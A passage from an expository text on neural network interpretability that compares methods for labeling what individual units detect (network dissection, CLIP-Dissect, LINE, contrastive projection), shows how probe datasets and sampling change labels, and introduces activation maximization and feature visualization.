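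Formulas can only combine concepts that the annotators marked. One unit received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and decided that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula gave them a clue, but they had to supply the concept themselves. Missing labels also affect their count of polysemantic units. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Somebody who had not noticed the rails would have put this unit in the second group. No search over formulas can determine whether such a unit detects one property or a disjunction of three, because that is a question about content.

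### Ordinary words matched through an image-text model

Broden's list is short because people had to outline each concept in the images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this work by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and its training makes the vectors of a matching pair similar, so it can be used to compare any word with any image without annotations. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as their vocabulary.

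Their procedure computes the similarity between every word and every probe image, then records the unit's average response to each image. Finally, it looks for the word whose similarities best match the unit's responses. A simple version of the score for a word $t$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high if CLIP considers $t$ a good description of all of them. The second subtracts credit from words that would describe the top images of many other units just as well, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. The version they prefer uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down.

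One test of the method used the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because the correct label of an output unit is the name of its class. The test can therefore show the effect of changing the vocabulary while the images stay the same. Similarity here is between the chosen label and the correct name, as measured by a separate language model.

| Vocabulary | Similarity to the correct name |
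|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Adding 17,000 words helped much less than switching to a list of 1,000 that contained the right answers. This difference is partly built into the measure, since a label cannot be identical to a name that isn't on the list. Still, it shows the bad lot problem in a case where the right answers are known. The procedure returned a label for every unit with every vocabulary, and when it used the class names, 95% of the labels were exactly right. Nobody knows which list contains the right answer for a hidden unit.

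A method can choose the wrong label even when the list contains the right one. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 267 output units have a class name that appears in Broden. Choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the right name for 58% of these units and network dissection for 44%. The comparison is probably a little unfair to network dissection, which was made for units with activation maps.

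CLIP-Dissect removes the need for annotation, but its labels depend on CLIP. Because CLIP compares words with whole images, the method confuses a feature with the objects that tend to have it. It gave the label "zebra" to an early unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to another that probably detects blue. It missed the feature of a unit that responds to white backgrounds. It can also assign labels that no probe image illustrates. With a probe dataset that contained no dogs, it still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds. Such a label is based on which images CLIP rates as similar to the breed, because the unit's response to dogs was never measured.

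Oikarinen and Weng compared their descriptions of hidden units with each unit's ten most activating images and judged the description a good match for about 65% of units. In a larger study, paid raters gave the descriptions an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly chosen words an average of 2.61, so part of the score reflects the raters' generosity.

### Labels that a language model proposes

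A large language model can write new labels instead of choosing from a list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop. It starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and puts the five that activate the unit most on a scoreboard with five random ones. Given the scoreboard, a language model proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average response to them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

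For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the loop started with "pool table" as a leading candidate and ended with "weightlifting", which activated the unit more. On average, 25% of the winning labels were not on the starting list, and each of these scored higher than any starting concept the loop had tried.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared methods with *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates images of a label and compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to ordinary control images. One of its measures is the probability that a generated image excites the unit more than a control image does. LINE averaged 0.95 on this measure and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. Some of the difference may come from the lists, because LINE started from ImageNet's class names while CLIP-Dissect had only common English words. But INVERT, a method that chose from the same class names, reached only 0.82,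 so LINE's loop itself seems to help.

The benchmark is nevertheless very close to LINE's own objective, since both favor words whose generated pictures excite the unit, and by default both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score dropped but stayed ahead of the other methods. They also used real photographs to measure how well a unit's responses correlate with another image-text model's ratings of how well the label fits each picture. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. A label can therefore describe what excites a unit well and still poorly predict its responses to most photographs.

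LINE doesn't use a fixed list of concepts, but its labels are still limited to what the language model proposes and the image generator can draw. For a feature associated with graduation attire, the starting labels were unrelated to that concept, and the loop never reached it. The generator had trouble drawing abstract proposals such as "weighted axis", so a label may score low because the picture was bad, even if the label is right. For a polysemantic unit, the loop may settle on one of the things the unit responds to and never test the others.

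### Contrasting examples

A longer list of concepts does not help to choose between two things that always appear together. If a unit responds to cartons and the probe images show cats sitting in cartons, "cat" fits the top images as well as "carton" does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding images that resemble the top ones but produce a below-average response in the unit, and uses them both to generate labels and to choose among them.

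One way to generate labels is to show a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) nine images that most activate a unit and nine contrasting images, then ask what only the first group contains. With three labels for each of 200 units, this produced 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images.

To choose a label, they subtract from each top image's CLIP vector what it shares with its contrasting partner:

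$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{p} - \gamma\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of the top image, $\mathbf{n}$ is the vector of the contrasting image, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to subtract. In a simplified space with one axis for cartons and one for cats, a photo of a cat in a carton might be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a photo of a cat alone $(0, 1)$. Without subtraction, "cat" has the higher score, so it becomes the label. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the vector becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the label changes to "carton". With $\gamma = 1$, the vector becomes $(0.6, 0)$, which removes the cat component entirely.

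Bouanani and colleagues evaluate a label by the unit's average response to generated pictures of the concept it names, as a percentage of the unit's strongest response to any probe image. For a ResNet-50, when both methods chose from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 31% and theirs averaged 34%. Adding labels from the contrasting prompts to the list raised their average to 41%. In three of the four models they tested, adding these labels improved the result more than replacing CLIP-Dissect's scoring with theirs, so the original list was a serious limit despite its size.

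The subtraction can also remove the right concept. One unit responds to elephants, and its contrasting images show other animals in similar places. Full subtraction removed so much of what animals have in common that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting at half strength gave "African elephant". Similarly, a unit that required both a cat and a carton could be labeled "carton" if its contrasting images showed cats. The problem was worse for a network that classifies skin lesions. Its top and contrasting images had nearly identical embeddings, so full subtraction erased much of the useful signal. Bouanani and colleagues also admit that their scores don't measure whether people find the labels useful.

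### Dog, pet or animal

Suppose a list contains "dog", "pet" and "animal", and all three correctly describe a unit's top images. The choice between them depends on granularity, or how finely a label divides things up. Suppose also that the unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, and that 70% of its firings fall on dogs, 20% on cats, 4% on other animals, and 6% on things that aren't animals. All the dogs and cats are pets, and none of the other animals are.

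| Label | Share of all pixels | Share of firings on the concept | Share of the concept covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4% | 70% | 88% | 0.64 |
| Pet | 0.7% | 90% | 64% | 0.60 |
| Animal | 2.0% | 94% | 24% | 0.23 |

"Dog" has the highest score by a small margin. If it were missing from the list, the same unit would be labelled a pet detector with almost the same score. If "pet" were missing too, it would be labelled an animal detector, with a score still far above the cut-off. None of the three labels is absurd, but they would lead us to expect different responses. "Animal" suggests that the unit responds strongly to horses, while "dog" wrongly suggests that it doesn't respond especially to cats.

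"Pet" and "dog" also overlap without either containing the other, since a stray dog is not a pet and a goldfish can be one. Images rarely show whether an animal has an owner, so a unit that seemed to detect pets might be responding to collars and sofas. Deciding between the labels would require images of strays, wolves, goldfish and horses, and the answer could still depend on how many of each the probe dataset contains.

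The choice between a broader and a narrower label also arises with real units. MILAN, a method trained on people's descriptions of units, labeled one unit "vehicles" where CLIP-Dissect had "buses", and Oikarinen and Weng marked the broader label as too generic. Bouanani and colleagues obtained "thatch palm" for a unit that another method labeled "palm". For the weightlifting unit, LINE's summary step proposed "table-based exercise", which scored lower, but Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the broader abstraction the unit has learned. If they are right, the highest-scoring label is not the best description of this unit. Scores differ in whether they favor broader or narrower labels, so the choice of score matters more with a finer vocabulary.

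### Features without a name

Every method so far depends on the feature having a name, or at least a short description. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20–30% of units have no simple explanation. These are the units that fall below a cut-off on their own matching score, but their evaluators still gave the descriptions of those units an average of 0.53 out of 1. Many of these descriptions are therefore partly correct, and a better list of concepts might improve them.

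A feature can lack a name in several senses. Broden has no entry for vertical rails, but two English words describe them. Other features may need a long description that nobody would think to put on a list. Räz also raises the possibility that a network represents something that matches no human concept because people cannot grasp it.

A failed search for a label can't show that a unit detects something people are unable to understand. Mu and Andreas note that the behavior their formulas leave unexplained could come from noisy activations, errors by the unit, or concepts missing from Broden. They also warn against treating the absence of an explanation as proof that a network lacks a concept. It would be more informative to show people images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then ask them to sort new ones. Someone who could do this reliably would have grasped the feature, even without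 a word for it.

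## How the probe dataset changes the label

Even if the right word is on the list, network dissection can assign it to a unit only if the thing it names appears often enough in the probe dataset. The same unit can therefore get different labels from different probe datasets.

### One network, two collections of images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They ran network dissection twice on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. The first run used the 19,733 images of ADE20K, and the second used the 10,103 images of Pascal, in which animals and vehicles are prominent. Both datasets are part of Broden, so using all of Broden mixes them.

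For 123 units, the best label passed the 0.04 cut-off with both collections. These seven show the range of outcomes:

| Unit | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 37 | boat | 0.043 | boat | 0.213 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
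| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The paper's main text counts 60 of the 123 units (49%) as having very different labels, and its appendix counts 69 (56%). Borderline cases may account for the difference. For example, the main text groups "runway" and "airplane" with the similar labels, which another reader might not. The comparison leaves out every unit that passed with only one collection, so it probably understates how often the choice of images matters.

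In the full list, seven units are labeled pool table detectors with ADE20K, but with Pascal the same seven are labeled detectors of airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TVs. A unit's score can also change while its label stays the same. Unit 37 is labeled a boat detector with both datasets, but its score barely passes the threshold with ADE20K and is one of the higher scores with Pascal. A score therefore means little unless we know which images were used to compute it.

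The choice of probe dataset also affects methods other than network dissection. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize 32 concepts from the same layer's activations, which yields one direction per concept. The classifiers worked well on both probe datasets, but the two directions learned for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. This doesn't prove that the classifiers detect different things, because two classifiers with different weights can still agree about most images. But it is premature to speak of "the rock direction" in a layer when the two directions for "rock" had a similarity of −0.02.

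### Whether two labels mean two detectors

Unit 239 might be polysemantic, responding strongly to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by looking at both labels' scores for each of the 69 units. Only 7 units scored above 0.04 on both labels, and the team concluded that polysemantic units do not explain the result.

The check counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which a unit has two good labels and a small change in the images determines which one scores higher. But it can't show that the other 62 units respond to only one kind of thing. A unit may respond to pool tables, for example, but that concept can't score if the dataset doesn't label any. And because the mask has a fixed size, a common concept that activates the unit slightly more can fill all of it and leave no room for the other. Two passing scores also wouldn't prove that a unit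 is polysemantic, since both concepts might share an unlabeled property, like the vertical rails.

### Why the label changes

Replacing ADE20K with Pascal changed several things at once. The simplest is that one of the datasets may lack a concept, in which case the unit gets the next best label. But missing concepts can't explain every case. ADE20K has a label for airplanes, "plane". Five of the 123 units received it, and all five became "airplane" with Pascal. Unit 435 could have received it too, but "runway" scored higher.

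Collections also differ in base rates, or how common each concept is. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to dogs, a little less strongly to shaggy rugs, and weakly to everything else. Suppose also that a dog fills a fifth of any image it appears in, and that rugs fill 1% of all pixels in both collections. The unit's mask always covers 0.5% of the pixels.

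| | Pascal | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs' share of all pixels | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of firings on dogs | 100% | 20% |
| Share of firings on rugs | 0% | 80% |
| IoU for "dog" | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| IoU for "rug" | 0 | 0.36 |
| Label | dog | rug |

In Pascal, dogs fill the unit's activation mask. ADE20K has too few dogs to fill it, so the mask mostly covers rugs and the label changes from "dog" to "rug", although the unit responds to every dog and every rug exactly as before. The check for polysemantic units would also miss this unit in Pascal, because "rug" scores zero there despite being the concept the unit responds to second most strongly.

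The last difference is in which things appear together. Airplanes often stand on runways, and an activation map this late in a network is too coarse to separate a plane from the tarmac. If most of the planes in a collection are on the ground, the mask will overlap with both. Pictures of planes in the air and of empty runways would separate the two labels, but a collection may contain few of either. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that images labeled "bedroom" in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20K show full bedrooms. The images that most strongly activate a bed unit will therefore tend to include a sleeping person or animal in Pascal and other bedroom furnishings, such as lamps, in ADE20K.

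The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed. To find out, one could use only the concepts annotated in both datasets, then resample the images until each concept is equally common in both. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from which concepts appear together or from how the images look.

If a unit's label results from an accident of the probe dataset, new pictures of the labeled concept should often fail to activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests for this during labeling by checking whether a proposed concept strongly activates the unit. The concepts it selected were about 1.5 times as likely to activate their units as those from the best earlier method.

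### Units in language models

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model Google released in 2018. Researchers often interpret BERT's units by reading the sentences that activate them most. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit, or a linear combination of units, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

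Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the interpretability illusion in BERT partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. If sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, the sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble each other. The top sentences for a unit might all be about sleep in a collection of health questions, and all describe somebody leaving in a collection of novels. A reader who saw only one of these lists could find a convincing label without suspecting the other pattern. A longer concept vocabulary wouldn't help, because the reader can already use any words. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis about a unit on several datasets.

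This is still a problem for newer language models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) looks for units in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts that the model's answer is made up. It trains sparse classifiers, which use as few units as possible, separately on three question-answering datasets. None of the 348,160 available units was chosen for all three datasets, yet each classifier did better than chance on the datasets it had not seen. One possible reason is that many units carry similar information, so small differences between datasets determine which few a sparse classifier keeps. It would then be wrong to call any one unit "the hallucination neuron", even though the units' activity does help predict made-up answers.

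Some measurements depend less on the dataset. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches units in one vision model with units in another that respond similarly. Most of the matches between OpenCLIP and DINOv2 stayed the same when generated images replaced real photographs. This is reassuring about the responses, but matching two units doesn't require naming what either detects. Choosing a word for a unit is a further step at which the dataset can matter.

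### Labeling as learning in reverse

Labels can also change by chance, even if a second probe dataset contains the same kinds of images as the first. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large this error can be by treating labeling as roughly the reverse of machine learning. Training starts with a human concept, such as "dog", and searches for a network whose output matches it on the training images, while labeling starts with a unit and searches for a concept that matches it on the probe images. In both cases, the network or concept chosen may fit those images better than it fits new ones.

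Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ be the true similarity between unit $f$ and concept $c$ over the whole distribution from which the probe images come, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ be the score on the sample. For a single concept that we choose in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

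For the IoU, $n$ is the number of images where the unit is active or the concept is present, because the other images don't affect the score.

A labeling method compares many concepts, and a large error in the score of any one of them could produce the wrong winner. Yan and colleagues therefore allow each of the $|C|$ concepts a failure probability of only $\delta/|C|$. Even if no two failures ever happen together, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every concept on the list is no larger than

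$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For Broden's 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence and 150 images in the union, this gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1197/0.05)}{2 \times 150}} = \sqrt{\frac{10.78}{300}} \approx 0.19$$

The error bound of 0.19 is almost five times the 0.04 cut-off. The error counts twice when choosing a label, because the winner's score may be too high while the best concept's score is too low. The bound therefore guarantees only that the winner's true IoU is at most 0.38 below that of the best concept on the list. IoU scores are usually smaller than 0.38, so this doesn't ensure that the winner is a good match.

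The same formula shows what a larger vocabulary costs:

| Concept vocabulary | Error bound with 150 images | Error bound with 1,000 images | Images needed for a bound of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden's 1,197 concepts | 0.19 | 0.07 | 3,400 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.21 | 0.08 | 4,200 |
| $5 \times 10^{34}$ logical formulas | 0.53 | 0.20 | 26,000 |

Going from Broden to the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect uses makes little difference, since the number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. (CLIP-Dissect has its own score, so the second row applies only when those words are scored with IoU.) The ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas make a larger difference because there are so many of them.

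These are worst-case numbers because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true score, including those near 0.5, which are the hardest to estimate. Most IoU scores are far lower. If the true IoU of a single concept is 0.04 and there are 150 images in the union, the typical error is about $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/150} \approx 0.016$. The calculation also ignores connections between concepts, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If "dog" scores too high by chance, "pet" probably does too, so there are fewer independent chances for error than concepts on the list. A bound of 0.19 therefore means that the theory can't guarantee the accuracy of a score of 0.04 from so few images, not that actual scores are off by 0.19.

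The formula also assumes one yes-or-no value per image for the unit and one for the concept, but network dissection counts pixels. Neighboring pixels tend to agree, so ten thousand pixels from one photograph provide much less evidence than ten thousand photographs would. The number of images is therefore a better guide to $n$ than the number of pixels.

Yan and colleagues also used simulated data to compare how quickly different scores stabilize as the sample grows. In one simulation, the unit is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%, so in a sample of 10,000 images the unit fires on about 500 and the concept appears in only ten. The share of the concept that the unit covers is estimated from those ten images, so it was much less reliable than the IoU or the share of the unit's firings that fall on the concept. Rare concepts are therefore harder to check, which matters for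 Broden because some of its labels have only ten images.

### Resampling the probe dataset

Drawing many fresh datasets and labeling the unit with each would be the most direct way to see whether chance has affected its label. The bootstrap imitates this with a single dataset. Yan and colleagues draw images at random from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size. On average, the new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original images and repeats some of the others. They do this 100 times, label the unit with each new dataset, and count how often each label is chosen. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs.

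The three image networks tested were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches. Network dissection needs a grid of responses, so for ViT-B/16 the patches' responses were arranged into one.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection: runs won by the most frequent label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
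| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the most frequent label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

The results for ConvNeXt-Base are the most worrying, because its units' most frequent labels won only 28 of 100 runs on average, even though every run used images from the same collection. If someone ran network dissection on this network once and published the labels, most of them would depend on which images happened to be sampled. The labels for ViT-B/16 hardly changed. Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection may be more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of a unit's response, but it also uses location on ConvNeXt-Base, so this can't be the whole explanation.

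The percentages don't measure whether the competing labels have similar meanings. A unit whose label alternates between "dog" and "pet" is less of a problem than one whose label alternates between "tent" and "bus", so the whole set of labels is worth publishing. Producing it takes little extra computation. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples increased the running time by about 30%, because the network processes each image just once.

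Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right concept is in the vocabulary, which the bad lot argument gives reason to doubt, and that this concept's true score exceeds every other by some margin. For IoU and Broden's concepts, a margin of 0.05 would require about 8,600 images in the union to guarantee that the right concept scores highest in 95% of runs.

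The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but all of the bootstrap datasets come from the same original images. If those images are misleading, nearly all the runs can go wrong together. The guarantee makes sense for 100 freshly drawn datasets, but it is hard to see how it carries over to 100 resamples of one dataset.

On their project page, Yan and colleagues describe stability as getting the same concept "if we probed with a different dataset". The bootstrap and the error bound cover this only if the other dataset is another sample from the same distribution, so neither applies to a switch from ADE20K to Pascal. If we resampled ADE20K's images 100 times, unit 239 might get the label "pool table" every time, and we would have no reason to suspect that it gets the label "horse" on Pascal. More images wouldn't help, because even with unlimited images from both distributions,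 "pool table" could be the best label on one and "horse" on the other.

A harder test repeats the whole procedure on images of a different kind. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for circuits, which are groups of connected units that together produce an output. It finds the circuit for a class in ImageNet, finds it again in datasets that show the same classes differently, and measures how many units the two circuits share. Labels should be tested this way too, and the comparison of ADE20K with Pascal is the closest to such a test.

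### Which images should count

If a unit can get different labels on two distributions, each correct for its own distribution, then the question "what does this unit detect?" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training data. A good argument for this is that the unit acquired any learned function from the training images. To measure the resemblance, they propose resetting the network's final layer and retraining it on probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, and they regard these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behavior each dataset can explain. But the figures also depend on the size of the dataset. If 60% of the images were used for training, as in their other experiments,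 Pascal supplied only about 17 per scene class and ADE20K about 32, so the final layer may have had too few examples.

Training data contains the same coincidences the network learned from, so using it as the probe dataset can't show which of two things a unit detects if they always appear together in it.

Someone who relies on a network cares more about the images it will be used on. Yan and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a unit that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. If opacity and the markings nearly always occur together at that hospital, the labels "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" will predict the unit's responses there equally well. At another hospital, "lung opacity" will not predict them correctly. Judging the label by the images in use would catch this mistake once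 the network had moved, but, oddly, the unit's label would then change with the hospital even though nothing inside the network had changed.

Scoring a unit on all possible inputs, instead of a set of collected photographs, would separate any two concepts that differ in even one possible image, but the label would still depend on how the inputs are weighted. An overlap score adds up pixels over a collection, so we have to decide how often each input appears in it. If every arrangement of pixels counts equally, nearly all the inputs look like static, and dogs and horses are too rare to affect any score. Any other weighting requires us to choose a distribution, as we do when we choose a probe dataset.

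It seems better to choose a probe dataset that fits the claim, using images like the training data to describe what a network learned, or images from a particular clinic to predict how it will behave there. In either case, the label should include the name of the dataset, as in "a horse detector on Pascal". A label that stays the same across datasets, like "car" for unit 454, is more trustworthy than one based on a single dataset. We can avoid the problem of weighting only if we look for the single strongest response instead of adding up responses, since a maximum doesn't depend on how rare the input is.

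## Finding the input that excites a unit most

The easiest way to look for the input that excites a unit most is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the one that produces the strongest response. But the collection may lack the most informative images, and a photograph shows many things at once. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. If grass also appears in an image built from scratch to excite the unit, we have better evidence that it contributes to the response.

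### Changing the image instead of the weights

Unlike training, activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Its objective is usually

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the unit's response to it. $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for unwanted images, such as very noisy ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. "Arg max" means the image that makes the value in brackets largest. For a convolutional channel, $a(x)$ is often the sum of the whole activation map, so repeating the same pattern in many places in the image increases it.

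The search has five steps:

1. Fix the weights of the trained network.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the value in brackets would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, the calculation that training also uses, finds all these numbers in one backward pass through the network.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient:

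$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the value barely rises, or for a set number of steps.

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure works for any unit whose response has a gradient, including a learned direction. For example, *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Following the gradient leads to a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, but a very different image might excite the unit more. They therefore ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit. In networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs, most of the starting images led to roughly the same pattern. With 20-pixel-wide patches, the search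 no longer converged on a single pattern. The best input found for a unit in a large network may therefore not be the one that excites it most.

### A unit with two inputs

A linear unit's response grows without limit as its input grows, so the search must limit how large the pixel values can get. Erhan and colleagues did this by requiring every image to have the same length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

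Suppose the unit's response is $a = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. In natural inputs, $x_1$ varies between −1 and 1, while $x_2$ is always zero. The largest response to any natural input is therefore 0.6, at $(1, 0)$.

The gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ everywhere. Suppose the random starting point is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and each step adds half the gradient and then rescales the input to length 1:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Response |
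|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The search approaches $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the response is 1. This optimum is proportional to the weights, as Erhan and colleagues note for units in the first layer. The second axis accounts for 64% of its squared length, although natural inputs never vary along that axis. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty, $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, gives the same direction, because the optimum is then the weights divided by $2\lambda$.

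A second unit with weights $(0.6, -0.8)$ responds to every natural input exactly as the first one does, so network dissection would give both units the same label on any natural probe dataset. But their preferred inputs are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, which have opposite signs in the second, larger component.

This difference between the units is real, but it may have nothing to do with what they learned. If $x_2$ was zero in every training input, its weight never affected the network's error, and simple gradient descent would leave that weight at its random starting value. Most of the picture would then reflect that random value. Real images don't divide so neatly into used and unused axes, but they fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and the search can easily leave that part.

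### What each constraint adds to the picture

Fixing the input's length does little to make an image look natural. Erhan and colleagues used a method in which pixel values could fall outside the range found in the data. When they tried to prevent this for the digits, the results got worse. Some of the patterns for deeper units looked like pseudo-digits.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the output units of a large image classifier, so they knew what each unit was supposed to detect. They maximized each class's raw score rather than its probability, because the search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They started from an image of zeros, which corresponded to the average training image. As the penalty they used the squared length of the image, which limits the total contrast but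 not how the contrast is arranged. The resulting pictures were recognizable, but one picture often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

Nguyen and colleagues restricted the search with a generator, a second network that had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of an image classifier. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $y$, called a code, into an image, and the search changes the code instead of the pixels:

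$$y^* = \arg\max_y\,\big[a(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\big]$$

The picture is then $G(y^*)$. The search also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The colors, textures and shapes are realistic because the search can only produce images the generator can draw. But the generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so it might be the reason a face is missing from a picture. Image quality tended to fall when the network under study had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator.

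Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got good results without a generator. An unconstrained search mostly produced noise with high-frequency patterns, partly because common operations that shrink activation maps create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search favors patterns that still excite the unit after small changes.

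Olah and colleagues combined these random changes with a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. They reduced the fine noise by adjusting the waves instead of the pixels and scaling them so that broad and fine waves had equal energy. Every image is still possible, but the search reaches different ones first. They couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads to different optima.

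This approach worked less well on later, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, or strength, from its phase, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes all the magnitudes at their averages over a collection of photographs and searches only over the phases:

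$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\, a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The full method also averages the response over random crops and added noise. Because people recognize objects mainly by phase, the search can still produce recognizable shapes. But every picture must contain the average amount of detail at every scale, even if the unit responds best to a plain blue surface. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

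### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still uses the older constraints. *SALVE* starts from noise and penalizes the image's norm and differences between neighboring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the units that contribute to a decision.

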